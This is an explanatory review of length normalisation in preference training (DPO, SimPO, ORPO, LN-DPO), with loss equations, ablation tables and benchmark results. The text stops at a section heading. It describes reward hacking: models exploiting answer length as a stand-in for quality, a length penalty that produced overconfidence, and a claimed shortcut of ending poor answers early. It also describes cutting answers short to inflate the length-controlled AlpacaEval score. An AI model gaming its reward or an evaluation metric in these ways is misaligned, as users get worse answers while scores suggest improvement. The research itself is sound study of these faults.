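# Length normalisation in preference optimisation and the risk of premature truncation

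## How preference training works and why answer length distorts it

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers then adjust the language model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Models trained this way tend to write longer answers than before, often with no gain in quality. Several methods, including ORPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, counter this by scoring an answer on its average log-probability per token, a step called length normalisation. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argued in *REFA* that a model can satisfy the normalised loss by ending poor answers early, without learning what made them poor.

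### How a model writes and scores an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The answer ends when the procedure picks a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The length of the answer therefore depends on the probability of the EOS token at each step, not on a separate setting.

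The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the EOS token included. A product of several hundred numbers below one is awkwardly small, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, x the prompt, y the answer and |y| the number of tokens in the answer. Each token's probability is at most one, so its logarithm is at most zero, and adding a token either lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. The average log-probability is this sum divided by |y|.

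The two scores can rank the same answers in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example, each token has probability 0.5 in a four-token answer and 0.7 in a ten-token answer.

| Answer | Tokens | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole | Summed log-probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0.5 | 0.063 | −2.77 | −0.69 |
| Long | 10 | 0.7 | 0.028 | −3.57 | −0.36 |

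The short answer has the higher summed log-probability, while the long one has the higher average per token. The sum measures how likely the model is to produce that exact answer, and the average measures how predictable its tokens are overall. Two training methods that differ only in whether they divide by length can therefore start from opposite rankings of the same pair, regardless of which answer is better.

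### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Learning from such pairs takes some assumption about how the marks came about, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

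$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

The older way of using this model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to the preference pairs, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

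Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: for any reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best possible model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. That relation also runs backwards. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the best model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute:

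$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected answer, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model. The first line defines an answer's implicit reward r̂ as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π_θ to its probability under π_ref, written here as a difference of logarithms. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. The function σ converts the margin into the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded preference. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small,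 and 𝔼 averages over the pairs in the data.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose, as a made-up example, that training then raises the chosen answer's summed log-probability from −55 to −50 and lowers the rejected answer's from −58 to −60. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.7, the probability rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.40.

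Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The size of the push depends on the margin, and is larger for pairs that the implicit rewards still rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one drops further.

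The reference model also reduces the effect of answer length. A long answer has a low summed log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and most of this effect cancels in their log-ratio. The log-ratio is still a sum over tokens, however. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trace part of DPO's bias towards long answers to this sum. Reference-free methods such as SimPO lack the cancellation, which is one reason they divide by length.

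### Where the training answers come from

The DPO loss takes the two answers as given, and developers can get them in several ways. Off-policy training uses a fixed set of answers written by other models, while in on-policy training the model being trained writes them. In iterative training, developers repeat the on-policy procedure in rounds, each time sampling answers from the latest version of the model, scoring them and training on them.

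Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran two of these kinds of experiment in *SimPO*. For their "Base" models, they used the existing pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For their "Instruct" models, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had the starting model write five new answers to each. A small ranking model scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. Meng and colleagues describe this setup only as closer to on-policy. It is not fully on-policy because they sampled the answers once, before training, so the answers become less representative of the model as training changes it. Gupta and colleagues report their best results from iterative, on-policy training.

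Claims about early stopping depend on whether the preference pairs are fixed or regenerated during training. When the pairs are fixed, an update can change the probability of each token in a rejected answer, including the EOS token, but it can't change the answer's length. A change in length shows up only when the model generates its own answers. In iterative training, those answers become the next round's data, so a habit of stopping early could reinforce itself in a way that it can't with a fixed dataset.

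### How length gets into the reward

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for quality while doing badly by the true standard. Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. They counted how often the longer answer in a pair was also the chosen one, then measured how training changed the length of the models' answers. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content and rose only as an answer approached a target length.

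| Dataset and source of its labels | Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Win rate of PPO over the starting model | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 55.7% | 100, then 230 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 59.6% | 203, then 257 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (synthetic preferences) | 63.1% | 59, then 94 | 63% | 64% |

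The labels favour longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer little more often than chance. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues fitted to these labels favoured length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length correlated at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Training with PPO then raised reward partly by making answers longer. When the researchers compared WebGPT answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On Stack, 53% remained, so length explained much less of the gain there.

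The last two columns of the table are the most troubling because a reward based only on length did about as well as a learned one. The win rates need careful interpretation, since they come from simulated annotators, which are language models that may favour length. But length alone doesn't explain the annotators' choices. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training towards a length evidently changed other features of the text as well.

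DPO also makes answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, where they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets with human labels. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5%. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a gap of about 8%. After DPO, the model's answers were on average twice as long, well outside the range of lengths in the training data. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, made them longer still. Something in training therefore amplifies the skew in the labels, which is too small to explain the effect by itself.

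Newer preference data appear less biased towards length, but training on them may still make answers much longer. In *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic preference dataset, chosen answers are only 7.5% longer than rejected ones, and the correlation between length and reward is 0.31. The longest of five candidates won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* takes these figures as a sign that length does not dominate, which is a fair description of the labels. But the length gap in the Reddit summaries was about the same, and DPO doubled the length of answers there.

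Some reward models now err in the other direction, against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. An older model could not tell concise correct answers from wrong ones, but it picked padded correct answers at a high rate. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

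Fixing one reward exploit can also open another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for every token. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. This result makes credible the similar complaint that length normalisation fixes one exploit and opens another. It is not direct evidence, because penalising each token is a different intervention from averaging over tokens, and the new fault was overconfidence rather than early stopping.

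### How AlpacaEval 2 compares answers

Most of the methods in this dispute have reported results on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

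This judge favours length too. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise and then to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. A verbose model could climb the leaderboard without being any better. Their remedy was to estimate what the win rate would have been had both models written answers of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms inside it:

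$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \cdot \tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{len}} / \text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{len}})\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term measures how good the tested model m is relative to the baseline b, and the instruction term measures how hard the instruction is. In the length term, Δ_len is the difference in length between the two answers. The tanh flattens out, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

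With this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the gain is likely but not certain. Changing the length of answers can still manipulate the score somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write.

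For a dispute about early stopping, a more important weakness of the length-controlled (LC) win rate is that it can give incomplete answers too much credit. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters each, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate of the resulting set was 3.7%, but the plain LC win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the bad results to shortness and corrected for it. The published benchmark includes a regularisation term on the length coefficient, which reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The attack is extreme, and no training method would truncate answers so crudely, but it shows why the LC win rate should be reported with a model's raw win rate and average length.

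### Short answers and truncated answers

Verbosity is length that training adds without adding quality. Brevity, its opposite, is not a fault, since one word is a complete answer when a user asks for the capital of Australia. Premature truncation occurs when an answer ends before its content is complete. If a user asks for the three steps needed to reset a device and the model emits the EOS token after the second, the answer is truncated even if its last sentence is grammatical and ends with a full stop. An answer cut off by a token limit is also incomplete, but the model did not emit the EOS token, so the cutoff is not evidence of how training affected the model's use of that token.

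Token counts cannot show whether training has removed padding or substance. A drop in average answer length from 400 tokens to 250 could come from either. To find out, somebody has to read the answers or have a judge model compare them with complete ones.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested how judge models respond to padding and truncation. Five judges compared 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair verdict would be a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the padded answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and two Gemini models did so by 40 and 24 points. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut one answer off mechanically, and every judge preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. This second sample is small, and a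 mechanical cut is probably easier to spot than an answer that ends neatly one step too soon. Still, judges with opposite length preferences agreed about missing content, which suggests that people who train these models could test for truncation directly.

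## The case for dividing by length: ORPO, SimPO and LN-DPO

Proponents of length-normalised methods object to summed log-probabilities for two reasons. The sum falls with every token, which puts a long answer at a disadvantage against a short one regardless of quality. Also, a model trained with a sum-based loss may still give the rejected answer the higher probability per token, which Meng and colleagues treat as the better guide to what the model will write. To address both problems, length-normalised methods divide the sum by the number of tokens, which adds almost no code or computation.

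### From beam search to a training loss

Researchers used the average log-probability long before preference training. Beam search generates text by keeping several partial answers, extending each by one token at a time and retaining those with the highest scores. If the score is a sum of log-probabilities, answers that finish early have an advantage because their sums contain fewer negative terms. Dividing each sum by the answer's length removes that advantage. Researchers also use the average when they test language models on multiple-choice questions, so that an option isn't penalised merely for containing more words.

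In these uses the score only ranks texts and does not change the model. During training, however, gradient descent can raise an answer's average by changing the probability of any token in it, including the EOS token. That the average works well in beam search is therefore weak evidence that it makes a good training target.

RRHF, a ranking method from 2023, put the average into a loss. With $\bar\ell_\theta(y)$ for the average log-probability of answer y under the model in training, the loss for one pair is:

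$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \max\big(0,\ \bar\ell_\theta(y_l) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_w)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The max term is positive when the rejected answer has the higher average and zero otherwise. The term with weight λ is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen answer without regard to the rejected one. SLiC-HF, a closely related method, compares sums instead and requires the chosen answer to lead by a fixed amount. Meng and colleagues tuned both methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. RRHF had the higher LC win rate in three of four settings, by 0.7 to 4.4 points, and was 0.2 points behind in the fourth. Averaging made only a modest difference in these comparisons, and the losses also differ in other ways.

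Meng and colleagues base their own argument for the average on how the trained model generates text. DPO scores an answer by comparing the trained model with a reference model, but only the trained model is used to generate answers. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability. SimPO uses the average log-probability as the reward, so ranking answers by either gives the same order.

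The argument is loose because chat models usually sample their tokens, and under plain sampling the sum of the token log-probabilities determines how likely an answer is. Beam search with length normalisation favours the text with the highest average. Meng and colleagues say only that the average is approximately the quantity that guides generation, and they present the harm from the mismatch as a hypothesis, so the case for dividing by length depends mostly on the experiments.

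### The three losses

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, appeared before SimPO in 2024. It converts the average log-probability back into a probability, $\bar p_\theta(y) = \exp(\bar\ell_\theta(y))$, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It then compares odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar p_\theta(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\bar p_\theta(y_w)}{1-\bar p_\theta(y_w)} - \log \frac{\bar p_\theta(y_l)}{1-\bar p_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

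ORPO keeps a supervised term on the chosen answer and drops the reference model. The supervised term continues to raise the probability of the chosen answer even when the model already favours it over the rejected one, so it counteracts any tendency for both answers to become less likely. It also lets developers train a base model directly on preference data, without a separate fine-tuning stage. However, Meng and colleagues got better results from ORPO when they started from a fine-tuned model.

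SimPO, or simple preference optimization, drops the supervised term as well. What remains is the difference between two averages, scaled by β, and a constant γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

The constant γ is the target margin. When γ is zero, two answers with equal rewards give a loss of 0.69, as in DPO. When γ is 1, the same pair gives 1.31, and the loss falls to 0.69 only once the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1. Meng and colleagues found that as γ increased, the model ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but the win rate first rose and then fell. A larger γ also tended to lower the average log-probability of the chosen answers, and a very large one could make the model degenerate. They recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a β between 2.0 and 2.5. These β values are far above the 0.1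 or less common in DPO because averaging log-probabilities over several hundred tokens gives a number much smaller in magnitude than summing them.

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed LN-DPO, which keeps DPO's reference model and divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. Meng and colleagues added a similar variant to their experiments in July 2024.

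$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) - \bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_l) - \bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-probability under the reference model, so each bracket is a log-ratio divided by the answer's length. The reference model already cancels much of the effect of length, so Ahrabian and colleagues justify the division by pointing to variance. A log-ratio is a sum of small differences, one per token, and a sum of more terms can end up further from zero, so long answers tend to have more extreme rewards. Whether dividing by |y| corrects this by the right amount depends on how those differences behave. If training shifts every token by about the same amount, the log-ratio grows in proportion to length and the correction is exact. If the shifts were independent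 and centred on zero, the spread would grow only with the square root of the length, and dividing by the full length would leave long answers with rewards that vary too little.

The table applies each loss to the four-token and ten-token answers from the earlier example, before any training. Each token has probability 0.5 in the short answer and 0.7 in the long one. The SimPO rows use β = 2 and γ = 1, and the ORPO row omits the supervised term and uses λ = 1.

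| Loss | Long answer chosen | Short answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 0.87 | 1.84 |
| SimPO with sums instead of averages | 2.66 | 0.44 |
| ORPO, preference term | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| LN-DPO | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A higher loss means a stronger push to change the model. SimPO's push is stronger when the short answer is the chosen one, because that answer's tokens are less predictable. With sums instead of averages, the push is stronger when the long answer is chosen. LN-DPO's loss, like DPO's, starts at 0.69 in both cases. So dividing by length does not make a reference-free loss neutral between long and short answers, because the loss then depends on how predictable the tokens are, and predictability may correlate with length.

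### How the three losses relate

Although ORPO's odds make it look unlike the other two, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, showed that its preference term is close to a normalised loss of the SimPO kind. Let Δ be the chosen answer's average log-probability minus the rejected answer's. Their bound is:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log \frac{\bar p_\theta(y_w)}{1-\bar p_\theta(y_w)} - \log \frac{\bar p_\theta(y_l)}{1-\bar p_\theta(y_l)}\right) \;\le\; -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta}{1-\bar p_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

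The bound holds because the log-odds bend upwards when plotted against log p. Their slope is 1/(1 − p), which increases with p, so the curve lies above each of its tangents. The tangent at the rejected answer therefore underestimates the gap in log-odds, which makes the loss larger. In the worked example with the long answer chosen, the true gap is 0.85 and the tangent gives 0.67, so ORPO's preference term is 0.36 and the bound is 0.41. Zhao and colleagues state the result for pairs in which Δ is positive. The tangent argument also holds for negative Δ, because the curve is above the tangent on both sides of the point of contact.

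The two sides differ by an amount of order Δ², so they nearly coincide for pairs with similar averages. For such pairs, ORPO's preference term acts like SimPO with no target margin and a β that varies from pair to pair. This β is 1/(1 − p̄) for the rejected answer. It rises from 2 to 2.5 as the probability of the rejected answer's typical token rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and Meng and colleagues recommend the same range of β for SimPO. The correspondence is not exact, because ORPO's factor changes during training and minimising an upper bound is not the same as minimising the loss. But ORPO evidently shares SimPO's central feature, averaging, so any fault in averaging is likely to affect both, though ORPO's supervised term might soften it.

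SimPO and LN-DPO are also closer than they look. Rearranging the quantity inside σ in LN-DPO gives:

$$\beta\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big] - \beta\big[\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

This is SimPO with γ replaced by β times the second bracket, so Ahrabian and colleagues describe LN-DPO as similar to SimPO with a margin that adapts to each pair. The margin is large where the reference model gives the chosen answer a much higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, small where the two averages are close, and negative where the rejected answer's average is higher. A negative margin relaxes the objective for the pairs whose labels are most likely to be wrong. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that LN-DPO may therefore be less sensitive to bad labels and less prone to overfitting than SimPO.

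Zhao and colleagues reach the same identity from the opposite direction, proposing that γ stands in for an imaginary reference model that gives every chosen answer the same lead over its rejected partner. In support, they added a target margin to DPO, which has a real reference model, and performance fell steadily as the margin grew. On this reading, SimPO does have a reference, but it contains no information about the particular answers, so it can't be used to detect when a sentence has become less fluent or an answer more likely to stop early.

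### Why sums inflate long answers

Meng and colleagues considered using the summed log-probability as the reward, which is the simplest reference-free alternative, but rejected it because it puts the chosen answer at a disadvantage when that answer is longer. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected answer has 100, and every token in both has probability 0.6. The averages are equal, but the sums are −153 and −51. To make the sums equal, training would have to raise the chosen answer's typical token probability from 0.6 to 0.84, lower the rejected answer's to 0.22, or do some of each. They argue that a model trained to close this gap artificially inflates the probability of long sequences, which raises the risk of degenerate output.

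With the lengths swapped, the chosen answer starts 102 units ahead. The loss and its gradient are then almost zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Training on summed log-probabilities without a reference model would therefore concentrate on pairs whose chosen answer is longer, regardless of the balance of lengths in the dataset. DPO avoids this initial imbalance because its implicit rewards all start at zero.

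Dividing by length removes the 102-unit head start in both directions. Zhao and colleagues make a related point from the gradient of LN-DPO. In DPO, every token's log-probability has the same weight in the gradient, so a 400-token answer contributes four times as many terms as a 100-token one. In LN-DPO, each token's weight is 1/|y|, so the two answers have equal total weight. They also report that LN-DPO produced shorter answers on average than DPO at every value of β they tried.

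### What happened without the division

The best-known evidence for length normalisation is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method and retrains the model. Meng and colleagues ran it on two versions of Mistral-7B and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers in both benchmarks, but Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical queries, does not correct for length.

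| Method | Base: LC win rate | Base: raw win rate | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: LC win rate | Instruct: raw win rate | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 34.2% | 20.5% |
| SimPO, no normalisation | 11.9% | 13.2% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 19.7% | 16.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% |

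Removing the division by length lowered the LC win rate by 9.6 points on the Base model and 13.0 on the Instruct model, more than removing the target margin did. The raw win rates also fell, so the loss of quality is not an artefact of the length correction. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive patterns in the outputs, as their argument about inflated long sequences would predict.

DPO also uses sums, yet it beat unnormalised SimPO on LC win rate with both models. Sums therefore seem to be harmful mainly when no reference model offsets them. The ablation supports dividing by length in SimPO, but provides less evidence about whether DPO needs it.

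Replacing an average with a sum also multiplies the rewards by the length of the answer, often a factor of several hundred, unless the developers lower β to match. With rewards that large, σ saturates, so correctly ranked pairs stop contributing to the gradient and wrongly ranked ones contribute at full weight. A fair test of normalisation needs separate searches for β with and without it, and the result could depend heavily on how thorough those searches were.

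For each trained model, Meng and colleagues also plotted the difference in average log-probability within each UltraFeedback pair against the difference in length. The SimPO model gave the chosen answer the higher average across the whole range of length differences. The model trained without normalisation ranked the rejected answer higher when the chosen answer was shorter, and Meng and colleagues concluded that it had learned poorly from such pairs.

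That conclusion depends on a measure that favours SimPO, because SimPO trains on the average log-probability per token. Suppose a chosen answer has 100 tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each, and a rejected answer has 300 tokens at −0.3 each. The sums are −50 and −90, so a model trained on sums has ranked the pair correctly by its own loss, even though the average ranks the rejected answer higher. The plot does show that this model assigns high per-token probabilities to long text even where the preference label favours the short answer.

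The rank correlations are consistent with this. For each model, Meng and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between average log-probability and length over a held-out set of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that longer answers are always more predictable per token.

| Model | Correlation between average log-probability and length |
|---|---|
| SimPO without normalisation | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.59 |
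| SimPO | 0.34 |

SimPO's correlation is close to that of the fine-tuned model before preference training, so the normalised loss added little to the existing tendency. DPO's intermediate value fits the view that the reference model implicitly normalises for length to some extent. But the correlation is a poor guide to how long a model's answers are. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter, despite its higher correlation.

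Across methods, the benefit of averaging is hard to isolate. SimPO had the best LC win rate of the methods compared in all four settings, beating DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. ORPO, which also averages, trailed DPO in all four, by 0.4 to 11.8 points. CPO also has no reference model and adds a supervised term, but it compares sums, so it is a rough counterpart of ORPO without the averaging. The two were within 1.4 points of each other in three settings, and ORPO led by 4.9 in the fourth. ORPO's results suggest that averaging isn't sufficient for good performance. It is more defensible to claim that a loss as simple as SimPO's needs averaging.

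### The 2026 re-test

A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, introduced RMiPO, a variant of SimPO that sets the target margin separately for each pair. To check that their method did not depend on length normalisation, they also reported AlpacaEval 2 results without it for RMiPO and four other methods. The other four include α-DPO, which blends SimPO's loss with DPO's, and SimPER, which directly compares the two answers' geometric-mean token probabilities.

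| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct: LC win rate, main results | Without normalisation | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: LC win rate, main results | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 20.3% | 40.3% | 40.2% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 30.5% | 44.7% | 42.4% |
| α-DPO | 32.3% | 32.0% | 46.6% | 44.4% |
| SimPER | 37.8% | 28.5% | 48.5% | 41.7% |
| RMiPO | 38.1% | 33.7% | 49.1% | 44.4% |

In Liao and colleagues' comparison, removing normalisation from SimPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct lowers the length-controlled win rate by 1.6 points, against 13.0 in Meng and colleagues' ablation on the same model. The raw win rate rose from 34.8% to 38.2%. Longer answers would produce this pattern if the judge favoured length, but Liao and colleagues do not report answer lengths for this comparison.

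The columns are probably not directly comparable. In the main results, the SimPO and DPO figures match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal on all four models, which suggests that Liao and colleagues copied them instead of retraining. The training data may also differ. Meng and colleagues trained their Instruct models on the models' own answers, whereas Liao and colleagues describe training on UltraFeedback-Binarized, whose answers come from a range of other models. DPO has no length normalisation to remove, yet its LC win rate on Mistral is 6.5 points lower in the "without" column. Something other than normalisation must account for that gap, which is four times the size of the drop for SimPO.

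Comparisons within the "without" columns are safer, and they pose the main challenge to the earlier ablation. Unnormalised SimPO beats DPO there by 10.2 points on Mistral and 2.2 on Llama, whereas Meng and colleagues found it 7.7 points behind DPO on Mistral. If Liao and colleagues' runs are sound, SimPO can work tolerably well with summed log-probabilities. A better choice of β, different training pairs or both could explain the disagreement. The re-test doesn't cover base models, whose only prior training in following instructions is supervised fine-tuning and which may be more likely to collapse.

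Removing length normalisation lowered SimPO's LC win rate in every comparison and SimPER's by 9.3 and 6.8 points, so neither result makes normalisation look harmful. But how much it helps is much less certain than the original ablation suggests.

### Who divides by length now

Several newer preference losses build on averaging, including SimPER and RMiPO, which use no reference model, and α-DPO, which does. Zhao and colleagues sorted the differences between more than ten DPO variants into seven components and tested which components improved results. Their combined method, RainbowPO, keeps length normalisation and raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate from 22.92% to 51.66%. In their ablation, each component of RainbowPO contributed to that gain.

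*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent use of LN-DPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems. The team first trained the model to imitate a larger one, then applied one epoch of LN-DPO with a β of 5, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The pairs came from a public dataset of the Olmo 3 project, in which a 32-billion-parameter model had written the chosen solutions and a 0.6-billion-parameter model the rejected ones. Much like earlier developers, the team justifies dividing by length by arguing that, with summed rewards, the reward gap between two solutions of different lengths partly reflects length rather than quality. This concern matters in practice for solutions that run to tens of thousands of tokens.

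After this stage the model's answers became longer on all seven benchmarks, whereas a brevity shortcut would have made them shorter. When Prignano and colleagues capped responses at about 61,000 tokens, accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on four. With a cap of about 127,000, it rose on all seven, by between 4.2 and 9.5 points, so the lower cap probably explains much of the decline on those four. They report no run with ordinary DPO on the same data, so the improvement may come from the preference pairs rather than the normalisation. Results from one small, specialised model also can't show how common LN-DPO is among developers of general assistants.

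### Training without a reference model

Ahrabian and colleagues defend LN-DPO's use of a reference model, warning that without one, a model could drift far from its starting point and lose abilities that the preference data do not cover. They fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium on a safety and helpfulness dataset, tested it on prompts from a different one, and calculated the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from those of the starting model. With each method at its best settings, the divergence was about 41 for LN-DPO, about 44 for SimPO and 55.0 for DPO. This evidence is mixed, because SimPO, which has no reference model, drifted further than LN-DPO but less than DPO, which also has one.

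DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO were nearly level in quality at their best settings. A reward model scored LN-DPO's answer above DPO's on 49.5% of prompts and below it on 49.0%, and SimPO had a slight lead over both. Normalisation helped mainly when the settings were less than ideal. DPO's results dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while SimPO's and LN-DPO's dropped less. For a developer who can do only a few training runs, that robustness may matter more than a point or two of win rate.

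Meng and colleagues acknowledge the risk in SimPO too. They concede that without explicit regularisation it could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which the model reaches a low loss while its output degenerates. They saw no collapse when they tuned SimPO properly, and attribute this to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general resilience of large models to further training, none of which is part of the loss. They do not say what form the hacking would take, but Gupta and colleagues propose a specific one in their claim about early stopping.

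## The case that dividing by length rewards cutting bad answers short

A loss that compares averages penalises a rejected answer until its tokens are improbable on average. Training is meant to do this by making the tokens less likely, but the average would also fall if the answer lost its most predictable tokens, which would teach the model nothing about why the answer was bad. Gupta and colleagues (first posted December 2024, last revised November 2025) argue that the predictable tokens tend to come late, so ending a poor answer early is an easy way to lower the loss. They call this the URSLA shortcut.

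### The shortcut in summed scores

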